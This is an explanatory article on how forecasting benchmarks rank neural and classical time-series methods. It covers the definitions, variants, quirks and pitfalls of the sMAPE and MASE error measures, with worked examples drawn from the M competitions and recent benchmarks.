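# Comparing neural and classical time-series forecasters with sMAPE and MASE

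## How a forecasting benchmark produces a ranking

Time-series forecasting is the prediction of a quantity's future values, such as next month's sales or tomorrow's electricity demand, from its past values. Researchers compare forecasting methods on a benchmark, a collection of series whose later values they already have, by measuring how far each forecast is from the actual value. They usually base the rankings on two error measures. The symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) expresses the error relative to the size of the actual and forecast values. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) compares the error with the typical error of a very simple forecast. Much of the interest in these rankings comes from a long-running debate over whether neural networks, which can train on thousands of series, forecast better than classical statistical methods, which work on one series at a time.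 A method's rank depends partly on its forecasts and partly on how the benchmark combines their errors into a single number.

### Series, origins and horizons

A series is one sequence of observations over time. The forecast origin is the last date whose data a method may use, and the horizon is the number of steps it must then forecast. A monthly series with its origin in December 2024 and a horizon of 18 needs forecasts for January 2025 through June 2026. Everything up to the origin is training data, and the values after it are test data, which researchers hold back for scoring. They often also reserve part of the training data, called validation data, for choosing a model's settings. The split has to be chronological because a random split, which is normal in other branches of machine learning, could put later days in the training data and earlier days in the test data, as *Forecasting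 Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) points out.

The simplest design has a fixed origin, with one cut per series and one set of forecasts. Spyros Makridakis and colleagues used this design in the first M competition, which they ran in 1982 on 1,001 series. According to Forecast Pro's *Out of sample testing*, the organisers held out the last 6 values of each annual series, 8 of each quarterly series and 18 of each monthly one. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) notes that a fixed origin suits a contest because the organisers never have to reveal any test values.

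However, it is a weak test of any single series. Svetunkov (2025) warns in *Rolling Origin* that an outlier or a sudden level shift can make a poor model look better than a more suitable one. Hewamalage and colleagues, drawing on Tashman's 2000 study of out-of-sample tests, add that the errors may reflect one phase of business, such as a holiday season, and be a poor guide to the rest of the year.

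With a rolling origin, the cut between training and test data moves forward repeatedly, and the method forecasts again after each move. In Svetunkov's example, a series has 25 observations and the horizon is three. The first origin is observation 15, so the method forecasts observations 16 to 18. Observation 16 then joins the training data and the method forecasts 17 to 19. This continues until the origin reaches 22 and the method forecasts the last three observations. The result is eight forecasts at each of the three steps, compared with one from a fixed origin. The training data can grow with each move or stay the same length by dropping its oldest observation.

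The household electricity study has 38 houses, 48 weekly origins and a horizon of 30 days, which makes 54,720 forecasts for every model configuration. All the origins fall on a Sunday, so the study's score for next-day forecasts covers only Mondays. Computing time limits how many origins a benchmark can use. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, uses up to 20 origins for data sets with fewer than ten series, up to ten for data sets of 10 to 2,000 series, and one for anything larger.

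### The competing methods

The benchmark compares models with three simple forecasts. Suppose a shop's monthly ice-cream sales were 110 last July and 40 in December, the last month on record. The naive forecast repeats the last observation, so it gives 40 for every month of the coming year. The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from the same season of the last cycle, so it gives 110 for July. Naive2 removes the usual seasonal pattern, carries the last adjusted value forward and restores the pattern. If December sales are normally half the yearly average and July sales one and a half times it, the adjusted December value is 80 and the Naive2 forecast for July is 120.

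The naive and seasonal naive forecasts are hard to beat on some data. When a series is a random walk, where each value equals the previous one plus unpredictable noise, the naive forecast is the best possible, and Hewamalage and colleagues point out that any method with a lower error achieved it by chance. They describe stock prices and wind speed as nearly random walks. The seasonal naive forecast is the best possible when each value equals the one a full cycle earlier plus noise, as the textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit* explains. Neither forecast is more accurate on all data. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) compares the two in eight categories of short-horizon tasks from GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark, and the naive forecast's error ranged from 13% below that of the seasonal naive forecast to 41% above it.

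Classical methods estimate a few parameters from one series. In *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, Hyndman (2026) lists the classical methods that a new model should have to beat: exponential smoothing, ARIMA, Theta and simple combinations of these.

- Exponential smoothing forecasts from a weighted average of past values in which the weights shrink steadily with age. Extended versions track a trend and a seasonal pattern in the same manner. The abbreviation ETS stands for error, trend and seasonality.
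- ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) usually works on the changes between successive values, and predicts the next change from recent changes and recent forecast errors.
- Theta, in its standard form, splits a seasonally adjusted series into a straight trend line and a second line with exaggerated bends, extends both into the future and averages them. Hyndman's notes on the M3 competition of 2000 list it, with two commercial packages, as the best overall by sMAPE.
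- A combination averages the forecasts of several methods. In the first M competition combinations were more accurate, on average, than the methods that went into them, according to MOFC's *M1 competition*, a summary by the Makridakis Open Forecasting Center.

Neural methods are far more flexible, with thousands to billions of adjustable weights. Early studies often trained a separate network on each series, so all of its weights had to be estimated from perhaps a hundred observations. A global model has more data to learn from because it trains one set of weights on all the series in a data set, though it still forecasts each series from that series' own recent past. *Monash Time Series Forecasting Archive* (2021) reports that global models do better on sets of series from similar sources, which is one reason the choice of data set can favour one family of methods over another.

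Pretrained forecasters, also called time-series foundation models, take the pooling further because their developers train them once on a large, mixed collection of outside series. A user then supplies the history of a new series and gets a forecast without re-estimating any parameters. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) defines this as zero-shot forecasting. Current examples are Google's TimesFM 3.0, Amazon's Chronos-2 and Datadog's Toto 2.0. Hyndman regards them as a real shift in how organisations produce forecasts, since one model replaces building and tuning many, but he thinks a shift in accuracy has not yet been demonstrated.

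The families also differ in how they are updated when the origin rolls forward. Researchers usually re-estimate ETS and ARIMA at every origin. With a neural network, they more often feed in the new values, keep the old weights, and retrain only occasionally. A pretrained forecaster used zero-shot is not retrained at all. A rolling-origin benchmark therefore compares ways of using new data as well as forecasting formulas.

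### Why raw errors cannot simply be averaged

Averaging each method's errors over all the series doesn't give a reliable ranking when the series are in different units. Suppose a benchmark has 100 series, one recording a firm's revenue in thousands of euros and 99 recording units sold in small shops. Method X is somewhat more accurate on the revenue series, but method Y has half X's error on each of the other 99. X can still rank first, because the errors on the revenue series may be large enough to determine the average.

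| | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| Error on the revenue series (thousands of euros) | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Error on each shop series (units) | 20 | 10 |
| Mean absolute error, all 100 series | 119.8 | 129.9 |
| Root mean squared error, all 100 series | 1,000.2 | 1,200.0 |
| Mean absolute error with revenue in millions | 19.9 | 10.0 |
| Root mean squared error with revenue in millions | 19.9 | 10.0 |

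X wins on both averages because a single series contributes most of the total error. If the firm reported its revenue in millions instead, Y would win easily, even though no forecast would be any better or worse. The root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error, is especially sensitive to scale because an error 500 times as large adds 250,000 times as much to the average once squared.

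Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*, recount that Zellner declared a Bayesian method the most accurate in the first M competition because it had the lowest RMSE. Chatfield re-examined the data in 1988 and showed that five of the 1,001 series dominated the RMSE ranking, while the other 996 had little effect on it. *Forecasting and loss functions* (1988) reached the same conclusion about the mean squared error, which ranks methods in the same order as RMSE. It found that good scores in the competition were due solely to a small number of series and arose from the scale of those series.

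In a survey of 145 forecasting experts from the early 1980s, practitioners chose RMSE more often than any other measure for comparisons of this kind, and academics preferred it even more strongly. Armstrong and Collopy later tested how well a ranking by RMSE carries over from one set of series to another. They drew five small subsamples each of annual and quarterly series from the M competition data, ranked 11 to 13 methods on each subsample, and calculated the rank correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average was 0.20 for RMSE and 0.70 for the share of series on which a method beats the naive forecast, a measure that ignores the size of errors. Winning by RMSE on one small collection of series is therefore weak evidence that a method will win on the next.

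### From forecasts to a ranking

Modern benchmarks remove the units before averaging across series. They usually scale the errors, average them over the horizon, combine the results across series and then compare the methods. Researchers must choose between reasonable options at each step, and the choice can change which method ranks first.

Scaling means dividing each error by something in the same units. For sMAPE, the divisor is the average size of the actual value and the forecast. For MASE, it is the average error of a naive or seasonal naive forecast on the training data. One conclusion of the first M competition was that the relative ranking of the methods varied with the accuracy measure. Armstrong and Collopy quantified this variation using six measures, which did not include sMAPE or MASE. The rank correlation between the orders from two different measures averaged 0.34 on 18 annual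 series and 0.68 on 90 series. Much of the disagreement on the small set must therefore have been due to chance, which will affect a large benchmark less. But even with a correlation of 0.68, two measures can easily rank different methods first.

Averaging over the horizon combines tasks that may have little in common. Hewamalage and colleagues observe that short-term dynamics can dominate a forecast one step ahead and be irrelevant 400 steps ahead, where trend and season may matter most. Suppose one method has scaled errors of 1, 4 and 7 at three successive steps and another has 3 at each. The first method is better at the first step but worse on average, 4 against 3. *Deep Learning vs. Statistical Models for Multi-Horizon Price Forecasting of Second-Hand Electronics* (2026) describes the common procedure of scoring every step, averaging within each forecast, and then combining origins and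 series. The household electricity study instead reports separate scores for the next day, days 1 to 7 and days 1 to 30, so readers can see whether the ranking changes.

To combine scores across series, researchers can take their mean, median or geometric mean, or rank the methods on each series and average the ranks. They must also decide what counts as one unit. In *It's TIME*, a benchmark for pretrained forecasters, Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) define a task as one data set with one horizon. They average a model's MASE within each task, divide it by the seasonal naive forecast's MASE on the same task, and take the geometric mean over all 98 tasks. Each task therefore counts equally, however many series it contains. When they treated individual series as the units, the models came out in a different order. However, each of these rankings covered only series with a particular trait, such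 as a strong trend, so the selection of series may explain some of the change. Qiao and colleagues call the right level of aggregation an open question.

The last choice is how to rank two methods when each wins on some tasks. Shchur and colleagues report two summary statistics. The average win rate is the share of comparisons with all other models, task by task, in which a model has the lower error. The skill score is the percentage by which a model reduces the error of the seasonal naive forecast, averaged across tasks with a geometric mean. Scored by MASE on the 100 tasks of fev-bench, a combination of classical methods has a win rate of 47.7%, against 45.7% for the Temporal Fusion Transformer, a neural network that trains on each task's own data. The neural network has the higher skill score, at 20.5% against 16.4%. Failed runs explain only a little of the gap in skill score. The classical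 combination produced no forecast on four tasks, where the benchmark substitutes the seasonal naive score, and leaving those four out would raise its skill score to only about 17%.

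## How sMAPE is defined and how it behaves

sMAPE is a modified version of an older measure, the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which divides each absolute error by the actual value. Suppose a shop sells 100 units after a forecast of 150. The absolute percentage error is 50%. If it sells 150 units after a forecast of 100, the error is 33%, even though the two numbers are the same. Makridakis used this example in 1993 to argue that MAPE is lopsided. Armstrong had raised a related objection in 1985, which Chen, Twycross and Garibaldi (2017) discuss in *A new accuracy measure based on bounded relative error*: a forecast of a positive quantity can be at most 100% too low, but there is no limit to how far it can be too high. Dividing by the average of the actual value and the forecast answers both complaints. The error in the shop example becomes 40% whichever number was the forecast,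 and no error can exceed 200%.

### One name, several formulas

The M4 competition, which Makridakis and colleagues ran in 2018 on 100,000 series, used this definition:

sMAPE = (200 / H) × Σ |y − f| / (|y| + |f|)

Here y is the actual value, f is the forecast, H is the number of steps in the horizon, and the sum runs over those steps. Suppose the actual values are 100, 120 and 80 and the forecasts are 110, 110 and 100. The errors at the three steps are 9.5%, 8.7% and 22.2%, so the sMAPE for the series is 13.5%. The University of Nicosia's *M4 competition* page gives sMAPE separately, although the official ranking used OWA, which combines sMAPE with MASE.

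Other formulas are also called sMAPE. Hyndman describes their history in *Errors on percentage errors*, a post on the blog Hyndsight. Armstrong's 1985 version, the "adjusted MAPE", has no absolute values in the divisor. Makridakis's 1993 version takes the absolute value of the sum of the actual and forecast values, and the M4 version, which Hyndman traces to a 2004 working paper by Chen and Yang, takes the absolute value of each separately. Some software also omits a factor of two, which caps the measure at 100%.

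| Version | What divides the absolute error | True range | Actual 100, forecast 150 | Actual 10, forecast −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4 | Average of the two absolute values | 0 to 200% | 40% | 200% |
| Capped at 100% | Sum of the two absolute values | 0 to 100% | 20% | 100% |
| Armstrong 1985 | Average of the two values, with their signs | No limit in either direction | 40% | −2,200% |
| Makridakis 1993 | Absolute value of that average | 0 upwards, no limit | 40% | 2,200% |

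The capped version is always half the M4 version, so it ranks methods identically, but comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. Oracle's *sMAPE* documentation gives only the capped formula. The Python library permetrics offers both, and its *SMAPE* page credits the capped version to Makridakis in 1993. Hyndman credits it to Flores in 1986 and shows the 1993 Makridakis formula with the factor of two.

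The other differences matter only when an actual value or a forecast is negative. A forecast can be negative even if every actual value is positive, for instance when a method extends a steep downward trend below zero. With Armstrong's formula, one such forecast can produce a large negative error and pull a method's average down, which improves its rank. Hyndman and Koehler (2006) pointed out in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* that negative values make little sense for a measure meant to be an absolute percentage error. Armstrong wrongly gave the range of his measure as 0 to 200, and the report on the M3 competition, which used the same formula, wrongly gave it as −200 to 200. *Time series model selection with a meta-learning approach* (2019) still used the 1993 formula.

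The confusion has practical consequences for M3, because its results were the standard comparison for new methods for many years. All its data were positive but some of the forecasts were negative, so the choice of formula affects the scores. Hyndman could not reproduce the published figures under any definition. The gaps are small for the leading methods. With separate absolute values, Theta scores 12.76% against a published 13.01%, and the commercial packages ForecastPro and ForecastX score 13.06% against 13.19% and 13.09% against 13.49%. The ranking is the same, but ForecastPro's lead over ForecastX shrinks from 0.30 percentage points to 0.03. A new method scoring 12.9% would beat Theta's published score but not its recalculated one.

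### Errors above and below the actual value

For positive numbers, the sMAPE of a single forecast depends only on the ratio of the forecast to the actual value. If that ratio is r, the error is 200 × |r − 1| / (r + 1). A forecast of twice the actual value therefore gets the same score as a forecast of half of it. Forecasts that are too high and too low by the same amount get different scores. If the actual value is 100, a forecast of 50 has an error of about 66.7, while a forecast of 150 has an error of 40.

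| Forecast | Absolute error | Percentage error, as in MAPE | sMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 90% | 163.6% |
| 50 | 50 | 50% | 66.7% |
| 90 | 10 | 10% | 10.5% |
| 110 | 10 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 150 | 50 | 50% | 40.0% |
| 200 | 100 | 100% | 66.7% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 900% | 163.6% |

Goodwin and Lawton (1999) showed in *On the asymmetry of the symmetric mean absolute percentage error* that sMAPE treats errors above and below the actual value very differently, particularly when the errors are large. If the actual value is 100, sMAPE is about one percentage point higher for a forecast that is 10 too low than for one that is 10 too high. For an error of 50, the difference is almost 27 points, and even a forecast that is 90 too high, at 62.1%, scores better than one that is 50 too low. They also found that the score can fall as the absolute error grows. The 1993 formula has this problem with negative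 forecasts. For the same actual value of 100, a forecast of −150 scores 1,000% and a forecast of −300 scores only 400%. The M4 formula gives 200% for both, so it no longer favors the worse forecast but still doesn't penalize the larger error.

The dispute is partly about what "symmetric" should mean. Unlike MAPE, sMAPE stays the same when the actual value and the forecast are swapped, but it gives different results for equal misses above and below the same actual value, which MAPE treats equally. In a benchmark the actual values are fixed and only the forecasts differ, so MAPE's symmetry seems more relevant to a ranking. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that sMAPE may favour a model whose forecasts run slightly high, though they add that this could suit a business for which forecasting too low costs more. sMAPE also treats forecasts of double and half the actual value as equally bad, which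 may be reasonable when a series tends to grow or shrink by percentages. Hyndman finds the argument over symmetry unhelpful because the right choice depends on the problem.

The name still misleads people. According to *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023), over- and underestimates of the same size contribute equal errors, and *Large Language Models for Forecasting and Anomaly Detection* (2024) also describes the measure as treating the two equally. The permetrics documentation warns of an asymmetry but gets the direction wrong, stating that forecasts that are too high receive the heavier penalty. Specialists make mistakes too. Hyndman admits that he and Koehler got the direction of MAPE's asymmetry wrong in their 2006 paper.

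### The level of the series

If the actual value is 10 and the forecast is 12, the sMAPE is 18.2%. Adding 1,000 to both numbers lowers it to 0.2%, although the forecast still misses by two units. This may be what a user wants for sales or revenue, since two units matter more to a shop that sells ten than to one that sells a thousand. Because sMAPE measures relative error, changing the units from euros to thousands of euros doesn't change the score.

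sMAPE makes much less sense when zero is an arbitrary point on the scale. A forecast of 12°C for a day that reaches 10°C has an sMAPE of 18.2%. The same forecast has an sMAPE of 6.9% in Fahrenheit and 0.7% in kelvins. Hewamalage and colleagues therefore restrict percentage measures to data with a meaningful zero.

Within a single series, the same absolute error also scores higher when values are low. If the ice-cream shop sells 110 units in July and 40 in December, a forecast that is 10 units too low scores 9.5% in July and 28.6% in December. Hewamalage and colleagues note that percentage errors in general understate missed peaks and overstate noise when values are small. This makes them a poor fit for electricity demand, where forecasters often most need to get the peaks right.

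The effect on a ranking can be large when a benchmark mixes series at different levels. Suppose one series has an actual value of 10 and another has 1,010. Method X forecasts 11 and 1,014, and method Y forecasts 12 and 1,011. Y has the smaller total error, three units against five, but X has the better average sMAPE, 5.0% against 9.1%, because almost the entire score comes from the low series. When two series fluctuate by similar amounts, the one closer to zero will usually determine which method ranks higher.

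### Zeros

When the actual value is zero, any nonzero forecast scores 200%, whether it is 1 or 1,000. The textbook chapter *Error measures* shows this and concludes that scoring zeros this way is not much better than ignoring them. Likewise, a forecast of zero scores 200% whether the actual value is 1 or 1,000.

When the actual value and the forecast are both zero, the formula divides zero by zero, so implementations need a convention. permetrics sets the error to zero. Element AI's *M4 Summary* (2020), the evaluation code for the neural method N-BEATS, gets the same result by replacing a zero divisor with one. Another common workaround is to leave these steps out of the average, which can reverse the ranking of forecasters.

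Suppose a spare part sells one unit in each of three months of the year and none in the other nine. One method forecasts zero every month, and another forecasts the average, 0.25. If the benchmark counts a forecast of zero as perfect when sales are zero, the first method has nine errors of 0% and three of 200%, for an average of 50%. The second has nine errors of 200% and three of 120%, for an average of 180%. If the benchmark instead drops the months in which both numbers are zero, only the three months with sales count for the first method, and its average rises to 200%. The second method's average is still 180%, so it now ranks ahead of the first.

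Counting a zero forecast of a zero actual value as perfect is the more natural choice, but if a series has enough zeros, it makes zero the forecast with the best expected sMAPE. Such a forecast is typically useless to anyone who has to stock the part, and Kolassa (2026) criticises this result in *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error*. Plain absolute error would also favour zero in this example, so the fault isn't unique to sMAPE. Kolassa concludes that the measure is "either unnecessary or dangerous" and that forecasters should stop using it.

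In 2017, Suilin proposed a version of sMAPE that replaces the divisor, |y| + |f|, with 0.6 whenever the sum is 0.5 or less. *Designing a double deep reinforcement learning selection tool for resilient demand prediction* (2026) uses this version because values near zero made ordinary sMAPE unstable on both of its data sets. In the spare-part example, this version lowers the score of the 0.25 forecast from 180% to 90%, still well above the zero forecast's 45%. Hewamalage and colleagues object that one threshold cannot suit both a series that reaches 1,000 and a series that stays between 0 and 1. The threshold also makes the score depend on units again. A forecast of 2 for an actual value of 1 scores 65%, but if the firm records sales in thousands, the same forecast scores 0.3%.

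In 2025 Slawek Smyl published a "sparse-proof" variant of sMAPE in the forecasting magazine Foresight. It is designed for series with many zeros as well as those with large values. Kolassa responded by calling for simulations of how any such measure behaves in a range of situations.

### Reasons to use it

Supporters of sMAPE like that it is a percentage, which the demand-prediction study calls easy to interpret and to communicate to stakeholders. This is roughly true for small errors. A score of 13%, about the level of the best M3 methods, corresponds to a single forecast that is 13.9% too high or 12.2% too low. It is less true for large errors, since a score of 40% can mean a forecast that is 50% too high or 33% too low.

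Another reason to use sMAPE is to compare with older results, since many papers report it on the M3 and M4 data. Hyndman considers this reason weak and sees little other point in using sMAPE. The forecasts submitted to M3 are available in the R package Mcomp, so anyone can rescore them with a different measure.

The strongest argument for sMAPE is probably its upper limit of 200%. If a method scores 10% on 99 series and fails completely on the hundredth, its average sMAPE can't exceed 11.9%, because the failed series adds at most two percentage points. MAPE has no such limit, so a single forecast of a million for an actual value of one could dominate the average. Chen and colleagues give the bound as the reason sMAPE is more resistant to outliers. NeuroBench's *sMAPE* documentation applies the same reasoning to a task in which models predict chaotic functions. Some predictions diverge to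 infinity, but a bounded error can still be averaged over several series.

Because sMAPE cannot exceed 200%, the five series that dominated the RMSE ranking in the first M competition could together have moved an average sMAPE by at most one percentage point, if all 1,001 series had equal weight. However, the gaps between good methods are often smaller than that. On the 3,003 series of M3, Theta's published lead over ForecastPro was 0.18 points. One series can shift that average by up to 0.07 points, so three extreme results would be enough to reverse the order. The bound also makes very large errors hard to tell apart. For an actual value of 100, a forecast of 1,000 scores 164% and a forecast of 10,000 scores 196%, although the second error is eleven times as large.

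## How MASE is defined and how it behaves

sMAPE divides each error by a number that includes the forecast itself and changes at every step. MASE divides all the errors on a series by one fixed number, which comes from the training data alone. Its formula is

MASE = [(1 / H) × Σ |y − f|] / [(1 / (T − m)) × Σ |yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ|]

The numerator is the mean absolute error over the H steps of the horizon. The denominator, usually called the scale, is the mean absolute error of the seasonal naive forecast on the T training observations. The seasonal period m is the number of observations in one cycle, such as 12 for monthly data. The first m observations have no value one cycle earlier to compare with, so the scale averages T − m differences. With m = 1, the scale is the average absolute change from one observation to the next.

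Suppose the training data are 10, 12, 11, 13 and 12. The absolute changes are 2, 1, 2 and 1, so with m = 1 the scale is their mean, 1.5. The next three values are 14, 13 and 15. The naive forecast of 12 misses them by 2, 1 and 3, so its mean absolute error is 2 and its MASE is 2 / 1.5, or 1.33. A forecast of 13 for all three steps has a mean absolute error of 1 and a MASE of 0.67.

Two variants of MASE combine the errors differently. The median absolute scaled error takes the median of the scaled errors instead of their mean. RMSSE squares the errors in both the numerator and the denominator, then takes the square root of the ratio. In the example, the mean squared change in training is 2.5 and the naive forecast's mean squared test error is 4.67, so its RMSSE is 1.37. The choice of variant matters most for intermittent series. In the spare-part example, the forecast of zero still has the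 lower MASE, but the average has the lower RMSSE.

### The argument for a fixed scale

Hyndman and Koehler introduced MASE in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* after finding that existing measures failed on ordinary data. They tried four simple methods on a series from the M3 competition, the monthly stock returns of Walt Disney, and the monthly sales of a lubricant sold in large containers. The returns and the lubricant sales contain exact zeros, so percentage errors divide by zero. In the M3 series, some neighbouring values are identical, so the naive forecast has no error at those steps, and measures that divide by the naive error at the same step fail. Every measure in the comparison except MASE gave infinite or undefined values on at least one series.

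They also considered dividing a method's average error by the naive forecast's average error on the test data. This ratio needs several forecasts of the same series, but a fixed origin provides only one for each step ahead. MASE can scale even a single error because its divisor comes from the training data.

A fixed scale also removes several of sMAPE's oddities. An error of 10 units adds the same amount to a series' MASE whether the forecast is too high or too low, and whether the actual value is large or small. The score stays the same if a constant is added to every value or the units change, so a temperature forecast has the same MASE in Celsius, Fahrenheit and kelvins. However, MASE has no upper limit, so one series with a very small scale can dominate the average across series, which sMAPE's ceiling of 200% prevents.

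### Why a score below 1 does not mean beating the naive forecast

People often treat a MASE of 1 as the dividing line between doing better and doing worse than the naive forecast. *A Systematic Review for Transformer-based Long-term Series Forecasting* (2023) describes any method with a MASE above 1 as worse than the naive forecast. According to *Forecast Accuracy*, a page in Yohou's software documentation, a MASE of 0.8 means that a model is 20% better than the seasonal naive forecast.

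The worked example contradicts this reading, since the naive forecast itself scores 1.33. A forecast of 12.25 at every step would score 1.17, even though its error is 12.5% smaller than the naive forecast's. A forecast can also score below 1 and still be worse than the naive forecast. If the three test values had been 12, 12 and 13, a constant forecast of 13 would score 0.44, but the naive forecast would score 0.22. *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information* (2026) correctly interprets the seasonal naive forecast's own MASE as a comparison of its errors in the test period with its typical errors in the past.

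With m = 1, high scores come mainly from the horizon. MASE divides the test errors, which come from forecasts many steps ahead, by a scale based on one-step errors. On a random walk with normally distributed steps of constant spread, the naive forecast's expected error at step h is √h times its one-step error. It therefore scores about 1.8 on average over a horizon of 6 and about 2.9 over a horizon of 18. No method can be expected to do better on such a series. For this reason, Hewamalage and colleagues warn against comparing MASE values from data sets with different horizons. The textbook chapter *Error measures* cites a 2011 comparison by Athanasopoulos and colleagues in which competitive methods scored 1.38 on monthly data, 1.43 on quarterly data and 2.28 on yearly data.

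The usual reading of MASE is less misleading when m is one full seasonal cycle and the horizon is no longer than one cycle. The seasonal naive forecast's test errors and the scale then both measure changes over exactly one cycle, so that forecast's MASE should be close to 1 if the series keeps behaving as it did in training.

Some people divide by the naive forecast's error on the test data and still call the result MASE. *Error measures* considers this a defensible measure but not the one in the literature. Recent benchmarks often bring in the naive forecast's test error in a second step instead. *This Time is Different* (2025) follows GIFT-Eval in computing MASE with the training scale and then dividing it by the seasonal naive forecast's MASE on the same test data. For a single series, the training scale cancels out and leaves the ratio of the two test errors. It doesn't generally cancel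 if the benchmark averages several series first, as *It's TIME* does within each task and *GIFT-Eval-CTX* (2026) does within each of 78 groups. A final score below 1 for a group means the method beat the seasonal naive forecast on that group, but series with small training scales count for more in the average.

### The scale as a weight

On any one series, MASE ranks methods in the same order as the mean absolute error, because every method's error is divided by the same scale. The scale can affect a ranking only when a benchmark averages over series, because errors then count for more on series with a smaller scale. A miss of 5 units becomes a scaled error of 5 on a series with a scale of 1, but 0.5 on a series with a scale of 10.

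This is usually what a researcher wants, since 5 units is a small miss on a series that normally moves by 10, but it may not be what a business wants. *A Trainable Reconciliation Method for Hierarchical Time-Series* (2021) objects that larger errors typically cost more whatever the size of the series. Statistically, the weighting makes sense only if past changes are a good guide to how hard the test period is to forecast.

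#### Constant and nearly constant series

If every training value is the same, the scale is zero and MASE has no finite value. With m = 12, the same happens for a series that varies within the year but repeats exactly every year.

Researchers handle such series in different ways. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019), in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, set the score to zero. Every method then gets a perfect score on the series, however bad its forecast, so the series doesn't affect a ranking by mean MASE. *Hopformer* (2026) leaves the score undefined rather than substituting a small constant for the zero, and *Beyond Static Leaderboards* likewise records undefined scores separately. The reconciliation paper suggests adding one to the scale, but only when training a model to minimize MASE. If used for scoring, this would make the result depend on the units, because adding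 one triples a scale of 0.5 tonnes but hardly changes the same scale written as 500 kilograms.

A nearly constant series is more dangerous because the software raises no error. Suppose sales are 10 units for 49 months and 11 in the fiftieth. The scale is 1/49, and a method that keeps forecasting 10 while sales stay at 11 gets a MASE of 49. In a benchmark of 100 series, this series adds 0.49 to the method's average. The method's sMAPE on the same series is 9.5%, which would not stand out.

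#### Short histories

With two years of monthly data and m = 12, the scale is an average of only 12 differences. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula*, measured how much the scale varies by chance by simulating many series from the same process. For a seasonal ARIMA process, the scale's coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.33 with 24 observations and 0.09 with 200.

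More data did not help with their other seasonal process, an exponential smoothing model with a trend. The coefficient stayed between 0.34 and 0.44 at every length, probably because the trend changes randomly over time, so some simulated series had much larger year-on-year changes than others throughout.

Ebrahim and colleagues conclude that the level of MASE is imprecise in these cases, but that the ratio between two methods' scores on the same series is much less affected. A noisy scale raises or lowers both scores together. It can still change which method has the better average if each method wins on different series, because the noise randomly gives some series more weight than others.

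#### Changes after the training period

The scale can also be precise but out of date. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that training errors may not represent test errors when a structural break, such as a sudden shift in level, occurs at the forecast origin or within the horizon. A change in volatility has a similar effect. If an exchange rate moves by an average of 1 unit a day in the training data and 5 units a day afterwards, the naive forecast for the next day will score about 5, and the other methods will probably score much higher than usual too. The series then affects the benchmark's average about five times as much as it would have if its volatility had not changed.

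Steady growth creates a milder version of the same problem. Castle and colleagues derived the naive forecast's approximate expected MASE, one step ahead, for several kinds of series. It is 1 if the values fluctuate around a fixed level or if the changes have a stable average and spread. If the growth rate is stable instead, the expected score rises with the length of the training data, because the small early changes lower the scale. For a series that grows by exactly 5% a year, the naive forecast scores 1.6 after 21 observations and 3.2 after 61. The same percentage error therefore produces about twice the MASE on the longer series. The yearly series in M4 range from 13 to 835 observations, so two series with similar growth can have very different weights.

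### Choosing the seasonal period

The benchmark's organisers choose m, and their choice can change the scale by a factor of ten. Suppose quarterly sales are 20, 40, 60 and 40 in one year and 22, 42, 62 and 42 in the next. With m = 4, every difference is 2, so the scale is 2 and an average error of 4 gives a MASE of 2.0. With m = 1, the scale is 19.7 and the same error gives a MASE of 0.2.

Unlike seasonality, a trend makes the scale larger when m is a full seasonal cycle instead of 1. If a monthly series has no seasonal pattern and rises by one unit every month, its scale is 1 with m = 1 and 12 with m = 12. An average absolute error of 6 then gives a MASE of 6.0 with m = 1 and 0.5 with m = 12. Using a full seasonal cycle therefore gives more weight to strongly seasonal series and less to series that mainly trend, which can favour methods that are good at seasonal patterns.

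In M4, m was 12 for monthly series, 4 for quarterly and 24 for hourly, but 1 for yearly, weekly and daily series. Weekly data can have a yearly pattern, and Castle and colleagues used a period of 52 when they estimated their models for M4. They learned the value of m used for scoring only after the competition had ended. The choice of m for weekly series had little effect on the overall M4 ranking because only 359 of the 100,000 series were weekly, but it matters when comparing methods on the weekly series alone.

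Other researchers choose m differently. *Hopformer* uses m = 7 for daily data, so its daily MASE values are not directly comparable with M4's. *This Time is Different* describes the usual practice as looking up m in a table by the frequency of the data. The Yohou software uses m = 1 unless the user sets another value, so users can easily publish a non-seasonal MASE for seasonal data by accident. When a series has m or fewer training observations, which is too short to compute the seasonal naive error, *GIFT-Eval-CTX* switches to the one-step naive error. Two series in the same data set can therefore be scaled by different kinds of error.

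### Davydenko and Fildes's criticism

Davydenko and Fildes (2013) made two objections to MASE in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*. They first rewrote it, for forecasts at a constant horizon from several origins, as a weighted average of ratios. Each ratio is a method's mean absolute error on one series divided by that series' scale, and its weight is the number of forecasts.

Davydenko and Fildes first object to averaging ratios arithmetically. If a method halves the benchmark's error on one series and doubles it on another, the ratios are 0.5 and 2. Their arithmetic mean is 1.25, so the benchmark appears to be better. Davydenko and Fildes regard the two results as equal and opposite, and recommend a geometric mean, which gives 1.

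The example is less decisive than it looks. If the benchmark's error equals the scale on both series, the method lowers scaled error by 0.5 on the first and raises it by 1 on the second, so a user whose losses are proportional to scaled error would be right to prefer the benchmark. The objection is stronger against people who treat 1 as break-even and take 1.25 to mean that the method is typically 25% worse.

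The second objection is that small scales, which are likely in short series, can produce enormous scaled errors. Davydenko and Fildes had data on 412 products from a European maker of household and personal care goods, where experts had adjusted 4,779 of the software's monthly forecasts. The adjustments reduced the error by about 6% as measured by MASE (from 0.96 to 0.90) and by 10% as measured by the geometric mean of each product's error ratio. For upward adjustments, MASE stayed at 0.97, while the geometric mean showed a 4% improvement. The series varied widely in length, and Davydenko and Fildes report that outliers seriously affected MASE. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the disagreement came from small scales and how much from the choice of average.

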